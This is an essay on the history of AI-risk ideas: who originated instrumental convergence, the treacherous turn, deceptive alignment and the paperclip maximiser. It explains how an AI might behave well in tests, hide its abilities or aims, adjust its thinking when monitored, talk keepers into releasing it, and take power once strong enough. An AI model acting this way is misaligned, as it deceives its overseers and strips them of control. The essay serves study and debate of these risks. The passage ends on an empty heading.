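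Some of Bostrom's exceptions go back to Omohundro and Shulman. In Memphis, Omohundro had described three cases in which a machine might change its own goals: when a goal refers to the way the machine stores its goals, when storing the goals takes up too much room, and when adopting a desire for revenge would deter an enemy. He credited the last to Shulman. Bostrom's 2012 list includes the room needed to store goals, goals about one's own goals, and changes that make a promise or threat credible. He cited a 2010 paper by Shulman for the last of these. He added that an agent might change its goals because others had preferences about them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two other exceptions, a weaker AI that gives way to a stronger one with the same goals and an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

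Bostrom argued in more detail that a superintelligence would have reason to seek unlimited resources, even if it cared only about what happened on its home planet. If it could build one self-replicating space probe, further expansion would take almost no effort, and it could use the extra matter to build defences for the planet and computers to plan how to run it. Caring less about the distant future wouldn't stop it, because it would give less weight to the future drawbacks of expansion as well as the benefits. He thought this applied most clearly to a superintelligence without serious rivals.

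Omohundro has the best claim to the first general argument for convergence, which he gave in a talk in 2007 and in print in 2008. He, rather than Bostrom, turned a vague mailing-list idea into a definite one.

Bostrom's name for the idea spread beyond specialists. In an exchange on the economics blog Econlib (2016), "instrumental convergence" is the second premise in a list about AI risk, after the orthogonality thesis. It is illustrated by a machine devoted to paperclips, which doesn't hate you but could use the atoms you are made of. The blogger replying found the wording of the first premise "jargony".

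### A formal model

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, of the Singularity Institute's successor MIRI, presented a mathematical model of convergence at an AI workshop in 2016. They credited its core idea to their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Their universe consists of separate regions, and the agent can use resources from one region to act in another. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

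U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked when an agent would take resources from a region it is indifferent to, meaning that the value it places there is the same whatever happens. Humans might live in such a region. They considered actions that return at least the resources they use, such as building solar panels that soon generate as much energy as it took to make them. They proved that if the resources gained this way would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them, every best strategy involves taking resources from the region. This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

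They illustrated this with a toy universe of bits, divided into two regions of four. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the first region, which starts as four 0s, and is indifferent to the second. It can burn any bit, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn two bits in the first region to flip the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns the second region, it can end with four. An agent that cared about the second region would also interfere with it, rearranging the bits there to suit itself.

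The model helps to show what critics of the idea would have to prove. In the model, the agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than taking the resources by force. Some had argued that powerful machines would cooperate with people because trade is profitable, but by this reasoning the argument works only while machines are not much stronger than humanity. Others had said that resources are so plentiful in space that machines would ignore the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that this would be true only if stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded, which they thought implausible when each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

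They wrote that the theorems are not difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. Much of the result comes from assuming that extra resources never do any harm and that the agent always finds the best strategy. No real system can always find the best strategy, and the model does not show at what point a limited one would start to behave this way. The model also deals much better with resources than with survival. The agent stands outside its universe, so nothing in the universe can destroy it. To represent switching it off, they would have had to add a special rule that some states of a region leave the agent unable to do anything, a solution they called "somewhat ad hoc".

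## Where did the treacherous turn come from?

A machine that depends on people for electricity and computers has a reason to please them, whatever its final goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew this consequence from his thesis about convergent instrumental goals. He argued that friendly and unfriendly AIs would both benefit from behaving well in tests, because people release the AIs they trust. The treacherous turn is therefore partly an application of an idea Omohundro had argued for in 2007. But Bostrom also concluded that good behaviour in tests doesn't show that an AI is friendly, and this conclusion is much harder to find in earlier writers.

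### The four parts and a calculation

The idea has four parts, and older texts often contain some of them without the rest:

1. Cooperation: while the AI is weak, it does what people want.
2. Foresight: it does so because it foresees how its overseers would respond otherwise, for example by shutting it down.
3. Poor evidence: its good behaviour therefore tells them little about its goals.
4. The strike: once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it pursues its own goals.

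The four parts describe Bostrom's central case, in which an AI hides its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them, but he did not require every part in every case. His AI that wants to make its sponsor happy starts with no hidden plan. Foresight comes in later, when the AI thinks of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Bostrom added that it might then conceal the idea until it was too strong to be stopped.

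The claim about evidence is a point about probability. Suppose engineers think an AI is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. An honest AI passes every test, and a deceptive one passes each test with probability q. After n passes in a row, the probability that the AI is deceptive is

qⁿ / (1 + qⁿ).

If a deceptive AI never slips, q is 1, and the probability stays at one half however many tests it passes. If it slips in 30 per cent of tests, q is 0.7, and ten passes cut the probability to about 3 per cent. If it slips in only 1 per cent, ten passes cut it to 47 per cent, and the engineers would need about 355 passes to reach 3 per cent.

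These figures assume that the AI's skill stays the same, but Bostrom's engineers keep raising its intelligence as they test it. If its chance of slipping up starts at 30 per cent and halves with each test, ten passes leave the probability of deception at 34 per cent. Further tests hardly lower it, because nearly all the information comes from the first few, when the AI is most likely to slip up. A spotless record can even be evidence of deception. If an honest AI makes innocent mistakes and passes each test 90 per cent of the time, while a deceptive one is more careful and always passes, ten passes raise the probability of deception to 74 per cent.

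The calculation gives no reason to think deception likely in the first place. Someone who starts out thinking that one AI in a thousand is deceptive, and that deceptive AIs never reveal themselves in tests, will still put the figure at one in a thousand after the tests.

### Ryan's hidden program

Stories about servants who rise against their masters need only a period of cooperation followed by an attack. Muehlhauser lists Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots grow in power and intelligence and destroy humanity. The robots start out as obedient workers, but their obedience is not a pretence. Good's machine of 1970 also had foresight, giving sound advice about staff until nobody could switch it off.

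Muehlhauser's entry for the treacherous turn itself is Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1*. In the novel Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo, writes a program that breaks into computers and copies itself from one to the next. The university expels him, and he improves the program on rented machines, adding features that help it avoid detection. The program, P-1 (short for "Privileged One", according to Kirkus Reviews in 1977), takes over 114 systems on its first day. Burgess sends another program to kill it, and when P-1 stops answering him he concludes that it is dead. Three years later it contacts him, having taken over some 20,000 computers. It explains that its instructions to look for resources and avoid detection had worked on it rather like hunger and fear.

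In the novel, P-1 clearly shows foresight, since it hides from people who would delete it. It also misleads Burgess, but by staying silent rather than by behaving well. Ryan presents this as one man's mistake and draws no general lesson about testing machines.

P-1 cooperates late in the story, after it has become powerful. It agrees to guard a military computer centre and, while doing so, compiles profiles of everyone it deals with. It decides that a Navy investigator is dangerous and kills him by altering a flight controller's screen. This is treachery, but P-1 commits it to protect itself. On revealing itself, it first asks Burgess for help getting better computer memory, which it pays him to develop. When soldiers come to destroy it, it sets off explosives, then lets them in to save lives. It detonates the rest only after Burgess dies trying to protect it. By leaving out this restraint,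 Muehlhauser's summary makes the plot look more like Bostrom's argument than it is.

Muehlhauser's timeline is more useful for dating the name. He wrote it in 2012 and cited Bostrom's book as forthcoming, so people were using the phrase two years before the book came out. They may have picked it up when a workshop discussed the planned book after a 2011 conference. But the timeline stops at 1993, so it has an entry for Ryan but none for Yudkowsky, whose later work appears only in cross-references.

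### Yudkowsky on safeguards that work for a while

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky rejected any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He wrote that such a safeguard might work very well at first but would "fail utterly in the long term". In a footnote he added that programmers should keep a "professionally paranoid awareness of the risks", even if all the evidence so far counted against those risks. This is close to Bostrom's claim about evidence. But Yudkowsky's reason was that an AI could outgrow its safeguards, and he did not suggest in these passages that it might be faking the evidence.

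He was also suspicious of stories about treacherous machines. In the opening pages he listed betrayal, enslavement and revolution among the themes of fiction about AI, and he traced such stories to human social instincts. A later section is headed "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity", and another heading describes selfishness as an evolved trait, which a designed machine need not share. This criticism applies to a robot that resents its masters, but not to Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which could work out without any resentment that it will get more decimals if it hides its plans.

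Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) contains a fuller warning about an AI that seems to work while it is weak. He illustrated it with a possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on photographs it had not seen but was useless in the field, because the photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

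The army's evidence was misleading, but the network hid nothing. It failed to generalise, meaning that what it learned in training did not carry over to new conditions. A few photographs of tanks in sunshine would have exposed the fault. Varied tests protect less well against a deceptive AI, because it may recognise a test and behave accordingly. To catch it, testers need situations that it can't tell from real ones, or evidence other than its behaviour.

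The AI that wants to please its sponsor is much like the tank network until it starts to hide its plan. It behaves well in the conditions its makers can test, but its behaviour changes when its abilities do. Bostrom had commented on a draft of the 2008 chapter, so he had certainly read an earlier account of this version of the treacherous turn, which involves no deceit.

### Shulman's comparison of cooperation and aggression

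Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered when an AI would fight people instead of cooperating with them. He thought Omohundro's drives less threatening in an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so, because a lower chance of winning gives the AI less motive to fight. Its choice depends on whether cooperating has a higher expected value than an attack that might fail.

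For example, suppose an AI values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and continued cooperation at 10. It gains by attacking when its chance of winning, p, satisfies

100p > 10,

so it attacks once p is above 10 per cent. If people could offer terms worth 60 to it, it would need a chance above 60 per cent. Shulman accordingly suggested that, if nobody could make AI reliably safe, people might still build systems whose demands for resources are cheap to satisfy. They could also commit themselves credibly to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it could get from victory.

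This comparison explains both why the AI cooperates and why it strikes, and the AI takes the human response into account when it estimates its chance of winning. But it need not deceive anyone, since it could openly state what it wants in return for staying peaceful. An observer might still reason that its good behaviour shows only that it does not yet expect to gain by fighting. That is the claim about evidence, whereas the comparison concerns what the AI will do.

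Bostrom's 2012 remark about the pi-calculating machine's "sinister turn" follows the same reasoning. He cited a 2010 paper by Shulman in that article, so he may have had this argument in mind, but two people thinking in terms of expected utility could easily reach it separately.

### What Bostrom added

The table compares the main candidates with the four parts.

| Text | Cooperation | Foresight | Poor evidence | The strike |
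|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | yes | yes | not stated | yes |
| Ryan, 1977 | late in the story | yes | one character's mistake | mostly in self-defence |
| Yudkowsky, 2001, opening chapter | safeguards work at first | absent | hinted at | safeguards fail later |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | seems to work | absent | yes, because of poor generalisation | fails as it grows stronger |
| Shulman, 2010 | yes | in the estimate of winning | left to the reader | yes |
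| Bostrom, 2014 | yes | yes | yes, because of foresight | yes |

Bostrom's contribution was to argue that engineers should discount a machine's good test record because the machine may anticipate what people will do. Good's machine and Ryan's program both anticipate people's actions, but neither writer drew that conclusion. Yudkowsky discounted good records on other grounds. Bostrom was answering people who trusted testing as a precaution. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed one form of it, testing in simulated worlds, in 2010.

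Bostrom also explained why sensible people might ignore the danger. In his story about the engineers, anyone who still objects to releasing the AI has several points against them. Besides the good safety record, past warnings have proved wrong, large industries have an interest in going ahead, and researchers will not throw away decades of work just as it is about to succeed. The public draws its conclusion from real data, so the scenario does not require anyone to be stupid or careless in the usual sense.

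LessWrong's unqualified statement that Bostrom "came up with the idea" is therefore right about the complete argument, as far as the known texts go, and probably about the name, but it is less accurate about the argument's parts. The first reason the page gives for a treacherous turn is that a weak agent may prefer to trade with others until it can take what it wants by force. Shulman had compared cooperation with aggression in this way four years before the book.

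The site has another page on the term, last edited in December 2024, which names no originator. On it, LessWrong members define the turn as the act of an AI that has been "pretending to be aligned" with human aims. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it excludes the AI that sincerely serves its sponsor until it thinks of the electrodes. A reader who knows only this page would therefore miss the half of Bostrom's idea that owes most to Yudkowsky.

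Under the five senses of "originated", Good gets credit for the first mention, or Ryan does if the mention must include a machine that fools its creator, as in his story. Bostrom has the best claim to the first general argument, but that claim is provisional because the SL4 mailing list had been discussing superintelligence since 2000. If a dated message there, or a passage in Yudkowsky's long 2001 document, warned of an AI deliberately passing its tests, the Singularity Institute's circle would get credit for the first argument. Bostrom would still get credit for the definition most people now use.

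### Danaher and the limits of suspicion

Danaher developed his blog discussion into an article for *Minds and Machines*, which had published Bostrom in 2012. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compared Bostrom's argument with one in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that God does not exist because some suffering seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. They reason that if the suffering seems pointless, it probably is. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to judge, and that God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that testers cannot conclude that an AI is benign from the fact that it seems benign, because its plans may extend beyond what they can see.

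Critics of sceptical theism object that, if it is right, a believer who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree could not rule out that a rescue would prevent some greater good. Danaher found a similar problem in Bostrom's argument, because an AI might hide its abilities as well as its aims. Bostrom had written that an AI might deliberately fail the harder tests to avoid causing alarm, and might adjust its thinking if it suspected that programmers were monitoring it. If so, Danaher reasoned, a dangerous AI might already exist, and Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might be hiding its abilities and waiting to act.

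Danaher saw two possible responses. One could find this conclusion absurd, revise the argument that led to it and go on with careful testing. Or one could accept it, in which case Bostrom was not worried enough and people should stop AI research altogether. Danaher declined to choose between them, but said the debate needed to settle how seriously to take scenarios that are merely possible.

The case for calling the conclusion absurd rests partly on a comparison with Hume, who argued that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Bostrom's argument is narrower. He argued that an AI's record of good behaviour might mislead us because the AI might be behaving well in order to reassure us, as a bookkeeper might while on probation. A person can accept this and still trust sunrises, bridges and ordinary software.

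The case for stopping all research leaves out how likely a machine was to be plotting in the first place. If its behaviour is no evidence either way, people should keep whatever estimate they had from other sources. Watson's engineers knew how they had built it, and nothing in its design made it a long-term planner. Danaher set aside infinitesimal risks and suggested that a 5 or 10 per cent risk might be enough to act on, but the chance that Watson was plotting was far lower. The argument becomes more troubling as engineers understand less about how their systems work, because they have little besides behaviour to go on.

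### Goertzel's sordid stumble

Goertzel had once admired Yudkowsky's work, and his praise appears at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2016 he objected that human values would be easier for a machine with limited resources to learn than to fake. His objection predicts a different outcome, in which an AI with bad values gives itself away while it is still weak enough for people to stop it. LessWrong calls this the "sordid stumble". In terms of the calculation above, Goertzel's objection amounts to claiming that deceivers slip often, so a short run of tests would be enough.

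He was right that deception takes extra work. A deceptive AI has to work out what people want and do it, as an honest one does, while also keeping track of its real goal and hiding every sign of it. But the extra work may be small. A goal such as calculating pi is easy to store, and an AI that plans to do its job well until it is strong has to lie mainly when people ask about its aims or examine its workings.

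Goertzel also considered only two possibilities, having human values and faking them. Training might instead give an AI a goal that matches human values in every case people have tested, such as making the sponsor happy. Such an AI would not need to maintain a web of lies. LessWrong's contributors argue that many tasks reward an AI for becoming more capable in general, while relatively few reward it for having exactly human goals. If they are right, an AI could become capable of deception before it had learned human values.

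His argument is strongest on the order of events. If an AI acquires human values while it is too limited to deceive anyone, then by Bostrom's own reasoning about convergent goals it would want to keep those values, and its later skill at deception would do no harm. Bostrom also allowed that there might be a brief opportunity to catch a machine with bad values, when it first realises that it should hide its aims but has not yet learned to do so well. He called this moment the "conception of deception", and thought that the AI might quickly cover up even this realisation.

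Bostrom and Goertzel therefore disagree largely about how quickly an AI would go from lying clumsily to lying convincingly. If this took years, its overseers would have many chances to notice, but if it took an afternoon, they might have none. Neither man's argument settles how long it would take, and the answer may differ between kinds of AI.

### Deceptive alignment

In 2019 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and several colleagues restated the problem in terms of machine learning. Their paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", introduced the concept of deceptive alignment, according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Deceptive Alignment*. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until it scores well on some measure. The resulting network may itself plan towards a goal, which may differ from the one the engineers were scoring. If it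 understands this, it may score well on purpose so that training leaves its goal alone.

Deceptive alignment has the same four parts as Bostrom's treacherous turn, but the AI foresees correction by the training process rather than an engineer switching it off. It strikes when it no longer expects correction, for instance after its release. Hubinger and his colleagues also explained how a hidden goal could arise without anyone choosing it, whereas Bostrom's story about the sandbox begins with an AI that already has one. For the behaviour to occur, they wrote, the network has to care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that it is in training, and expect the training to end.

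Some older work had anticipated parts of this. The encyclopedia traces the idea that a system might learn a substitute for the intended goal to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and to posts from MIRI and LessWrong during the 2010s. For this problem it recommends interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish an honest system from a deceptive one. Bostrom had already raised a doubt about this remedy by suggesting that a monitored AI might adjust its thoughts. That would probably be harder than adjusting its answers, especially if the AI did not know what the inspectors were looking for.

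Since 2024 researchers have run experiments that look for such behaviour in real models, and others have tried to produce it in much simpler agents that learn by trial and error. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used an environment based on an example from the video game *A Link to the Past*. No treacherous turn appeared naturally, even after several changes to the environment meant to encourage one. The researchers could produce it only by deliberately training it in, using techniques for planting a hidden behaviour in an agent. Agents this simple may have no concept of an overseer who might respond, and without foresight they would have no reason to wait.

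## Who gets credit for an idea that grew on a mailing list?

The best-known example in the debate about AI risk is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Bostrom has the best claim to the complete argument for the treacherous turn, but it is harder to say who deserves credit for the paperclip maximiser. He and Yudkowsky both used it in 2003, within five months of each other, after more than four years of arguing about superintelligence.

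### Paperclips in 2003

The earliest known use of the paperclip example is in a post that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians' list on 11 March 2003. He was explaining why hostile AIs disturbed him, and described them as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not explain them.

Bostrom used the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper for a conference on systems research held in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August. The first time, he argued that machines need not have human motives. One might want only to serve humanity, while another might want something "completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change its goal. The second time, he imagined a well-meaning team of programmers making "a big mistake" in designing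 a machine's goal system, after which it turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The paper seems to have been on his website by 5 August, and it is the earliest known text that works the example out.

Going by the dates, Yudkowsky used the example first. But authors normally submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written his before March. Yudkowsky's casual tone would also make sense if he and his readers already knew the example from elsewhere.

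Bostrom did cite Yudkowsky in the paper for two other ideas. One was that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. The other was that an AI confined to an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it, for which he cited Yudkowsky's web page on the "AI box" experiment as preliminary evidence. Yudkowsky described the first trial in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript. Someone on a mailing list had insisted that he could always refuse to let an AI out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in an online chat and pay the man $10 if he still refused after a couple of hours. The man later announced in a signed message that he had let Yudkowsky out.

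Bostrom was therefore willing to credit Yudkowsky and to cite a web page that no journal had reviewed, but he credited nobody for the paperclip example. He may have thought of it himself, considered it too trivial to need a source, or heard it in conversation and had nothing to cite.

The choice of object suggests that one man took the example from the other, or that both took it from the same discussion. They could easily have thought of a pointless goal separately, but a writer who wants a trivial object could just as well choose buttons, stamps or teaspoons. If there were fifty equally obvious choices, two writers working separately would pick the same one only one time in fifty. Paperclips were probably more obvious than most, since an animated paperclip had offered advice to users of Microsoft Office, but coincidence is still the less likely explanation. The shared choice doesn't show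 who thought of the example first.

### What Yudkowsky remembers

Harris asked on the podcast whether the paperclip example came from Bostrom. Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me", then added, "It could still be Bostrom." He had asked somebody to search the archives of the mailing list where he thought the idea had begun, and that person found no mention of paperclips earlier than Yudkowsky's.

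Yudkowsky recalled someone asking what right people had to constrain minds smarter than their own. He told Harris that he had a lot of sympathy with the sentiment, which is close to the position he had taken against Bostrom in 1998. He remembered answering that an AI might end up with a "randomly rolled" utility function whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip.

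The post of 11 March 2003 does not match this memory, because the machine in it simply manufactures paperclips. Either the post he remembers is still missing, or he has combined an old post with later ideas. He evidently believes it exists, because in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who found it on the Extropians' list or SL4. Nobody appears to have claimed the money.

In 2026 a forum member had an AI program search both archives for earlier mentions of paperclips, and it found none. But the program also wrongly reported that paperclips first came up on SL4 in June 2004. Yudkowsky had written there about a "paperclip optimization process" on 15 February 2004. Because the search missed that post, it can't rule out an earlier one.

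### A badly chosen goal or a goal nobody chose

The page history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* shows that members have changed their account of the example's origin several times. In an early version, they wrote that Bostrom had first described it in 2003. They later traced it to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", and then to Yudkowsky alone. In April 2026 they still credited Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians' mailing list.

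The editors also renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer", because they thought most people had drawn the wrong lesson from it. In the common reading, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment: people gave the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people aim at one goal and the machine ends up with another that nobody chose. The editors first presented this as the example's original meaning, then changed the wording to "Yudkowsky has since stated".

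Yudkowsky told Harris why he disliked the version in which a factory's AI takes over the universe. He expected the first general AI to come from a laboratory set up to build one, and he didn't think its makers would be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He compared such stories to Hollywood plots, which need somebody to be stupid. He worried instead that engineers don't know how to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep it, so the AI may end up with a worthless one.

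The two men's lessons were fairly close in 2003. Bostrom's well-meaning programmers did not want paperclips either. He did not say what their mistake was, and they could have made it while pursuing a quite different goal. The factory appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), where designers give an AI that manages production the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If Bostrom is responsible for the reading Yudkowsky dislikes, it is mainly because of this book.

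Yudkowsky's early posts don't contain the lesson he later drew. In February 2004 he used the paperclip example to explain how a machine could keep the same goal while it learned. Another subscriber, Keith Henson, suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might move on to plastic ones, then report covers, then magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" He added that people who wanted something else should not build such a machine, which suggests he had in mind a builder who knows what the goal is.

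He may still be right about what he thought at the time. His 2004 paper describes a machine that covers the solar system with smiley faces. That machine is very close to the one he remembers, but it makes a different shape. He was slow to object to the popular version, though. In January 2023 a commenter in the forum thread *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* asked why someone with a popular blog had let almost everyone misunderstand his metaphor for a decade and then corrected them in an unclear tweet.

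Credit therefore depends partly on which version someone means. Yudkowsky made the earliest known mention of a machine devoted to paperclips, and Bostrom wrote the earliest known scenario. The factory version is Bostrom's, and the random-goal version is Yudkowsky's, although his first datable statement of it with paperclips came years later.

### The machine with a mathematical problem

An older example, the machine that turns everything into computers to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, has an even less certain origin. In February 2022, Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* credited this machine to Marvin Minsky and the paperclip maximiser to Bostrom. The usual source for the attribution to Minsky is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which reports that he once suggested the idea. No dated text in Minsky's own words has turned up.

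The dated versions of the example came later. Yudkowsky used it in *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001 as an objection a sceptic might raise, so he may have expected readers to know it already. Bostrom used it in "Existential Risks", published in March 2002, to illustrate what could happen if designers mistakenly made a subgoal into a supergoal. His machine, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

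In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's versions the machine consumes the solar system, while in Minsky's it consumes only the Earth. The shared detail suggests that Bostrom had read Yudkowsky's version, or that both had heard the same one. They could have got the basic idea directly from Minsky. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces Wikipedia's list of notable subscribers, which includes him. If he told the story on the mailing list, the post may survive, but he could equally well have told it in a lecture or over dinner.

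A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is worth having, so the only thing wrong with the mathematical machine is the means it uses. The paperclip machine also has a worthless goal and never finishes, like the pi-calculating machine in Bostrom's 2012 article.

### Why the record misleads

Until 2012 a web search would have found Bostrom's papers but not the posts on the Extropians' list. Wei Dai, replying to Muehlhauser under *AI Risk & Opportunity*, explained that the site hosting the archive was set to block search engines, so none of its posts appeared in Google. Before he made a copy that search engines could read, writers looking for the source of an idea had no easy way to find an earlier message on the list.

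Muehlhauser first believed that the posts from some years were private, but some of them are now easy to read online. In one of these, *Nanotechnology*, posted on 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) copied the list on a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. Other subscribers had talked about approaching this person but had not done it, and Yudkowsky, who was seventeen, complained that the idea of actually doing something was foreign to them.

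Max More wrote in his comment on Roots of Progress that many ideas people now call prophetic were on the list in the early 1990s, and that the novelist Charles Stross drew on it for *Accelerando*. He may well be right, but nobody can check his claim about the ideas because the posts from those years are not public. More also wrote that Hal Finney and other Extropians created Bitcoin, although nobody has established who invented it, so he is not always careful about credit.

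The later years have gaps too. The original archive ends when the list moved to a new platform after technical trouble. The online tool for browsing it now includes the successor list, for a total of 256,000 messages over twenty years. One user said the new archive begins about eighteen months after the old one stops. The old archive contains Yudkowsky's post of March 2003, so any gap must come after that. Missing posts could not change who mentioned paperclips first, but they could show how subscribers took up the example. Most of the web links in the old messages are dead.

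Even a complete archive would be hard to search, because the tool groups messages by keyword and topic but can't search by meaning. Somebody looking for "paperclip" would miss an earlier post about a machine whose goal was to make thimbles, and that post would be the real first mention if the idea matters more than the wording.

Academic citation makes the problem worse because an idea from the list could usually get into a bibliography only once somebody had turned it into a document, though not necessarily a journal article. Of the ten entries in the reference list of Bostrom's 2003 paper, three are online publications from the transhumanist circle, but none is an individual email. One of the three is Robin Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, which had a title, an editor and a web address. Posts from that debate also have their own page on a university website, Finney, Hanson and colleagues'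 *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

Citations of web documents can mislead as well. Bostrom dated Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, two years after its release. A reader who relied on his reference list would think Yudkowsky had written about friendly AI in the same year as Bostrom, or even after him.

### Multiple discovery and fame

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton thought many discoveries look like one person's work only because others gave up, or never published, when they learned that someone else had made the discovery first. Several people are likely to reach the same idea if it follows naturally from what they already know.

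Good's argument about the off switch and Vinge's about confinement are probably an example of Merton's pattern of independent discovery. Muehlhauser gave this sort of case as one reason for compiling his timeline. He hoped it would reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions about AI independently. The pattern fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky less well, because they read the same mailing list and argued with each other on it.

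Merton's 1968 account of the Matthew effect is more useful here. He named it after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have plenty. When a famous scientist and an obscure one make the same discovery, the famous one tends to get the credit. Merton saw that this was unfair, but he also thought it could help science, because people notice a discovery sooner when it has a well-known name attached.

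Bostrom was not famous in 2003, but he was by 2017. That November, Rhizome's essay *Bostrom's Basilisk* traced the online game *Paperclips* to one of his thought experiments. The essay credited him because general readers would have heard of him, not out of admiration, as it also called him a "court philosopher" to billionaires.

However, a person's fame varies between communities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a reader of Yudkowsky, discussed the paperclip maximiser on his blog as part of Yudkowsky's work. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky is more famous than Bostrom, so the Matthew effect could also help to explain why members moved the credit from Bostrom to him. The post of 11 March gave them evidence for the change, but it doesn't establish who thought of the example.

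Some people have considered status when choosing whom to mention. After Muehlhauser posted a list of academic work related to LessWrong, a member who ran a local group worried that newcomers took them for "some wacko internet cult". Another advised mentioning Oxford, Vinge and cognitive science instead of the internet, because the internet had low status. Someone who followed this advice would be telling the truth, but a newcomer might think the ideas came from Oxford.

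In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler jokingly proposed Stigler's law of eponymy, which holds that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He named Merton as the law's real discoverer so that it would apply to itself. The law is a useful warning against trusting labels such as "Bostrom's paperclip maximiser", but it is poor evidence that any particular label is wrong, because someone can almost always find an earlier discoverer if a vague hint counts as a discovery.

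### What the LessWrong essays left out

The mailing-list circle also failed to credit academics. In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012), Muehlhauser listed work that Yudkowsky, a colleague at the Singularity Institute, had not cited in the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning, philosophy and AI for LessWrong.

Much of what he listed was textbook material, such as evolutionary biology and the psychology of bias. He thought readers were more likely to miss the philosophical parallels. Yudkowsky's theory of ethics had much in common with those of Frank Jackson and Peter Railton, and faced some of the same objections. His answer to the problem of free will was ordinary compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if physical laws determine what they do.

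Muehlhauser's clearest case of independent discovery came from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under standard causal reasoning, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Yudkowsky proposed in 2009 and 2010 that the agent should add its own decision process to the causal diagram, cut the links leading into it, and choose the decision with the best expected result. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published essentially the same procedure in 2003 and 2005, and Muehlhauser did not think Yudkowsky had come across it.

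A commenter replied that Spohn lacked an important part of Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky treated a decision as the output of an algorithm, which two separate agents might both be running. This gave such agents a reason to cooperate even if they met only once, and the commenter thought Spohn had found no good argument for that. Muehlhauser had already said that the two theories differed greatly in motivation and later development. The procedure they share is a better example of multiple discovery than the theories as a whole.

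Muehlhauser divided earlier work on AI into what Yudkowsky had cited, including work by Good and Vinge, and what he had not. He guessed that Yudkowsky had read some of the uncited work, including Minsky's 1984 afterword, Bostrom's 1997 paper and a 1999 book by Moravec. He thought Yudkowsky had probably not read the rest, which included a 1970 work by Good, Laszlo Versenyi's work on whether robots can be moral, and a 1974 work in which Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might make the human race redundant.

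Muehlhauser warned that without these references, readers would think the essays more original than they were, and LessWrong's views more eccentric. He thought most of the content was probably original and was not accusing Yudkowsky of taking other people's work. He also doubted that hunting for references would have been a good use of Yudkowsky's time. He said he had not looked very hard for parallels, so the list does not measure how much Yudkowsky had reinvented.

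Both omissions deprived people of credit, but one is easier to repair. Muehlhauser could list the missing journal articles and books in a single post because libraries keep them with their dates, but nobody can do that for lost messages or for conversations.

### How to cite such an idea

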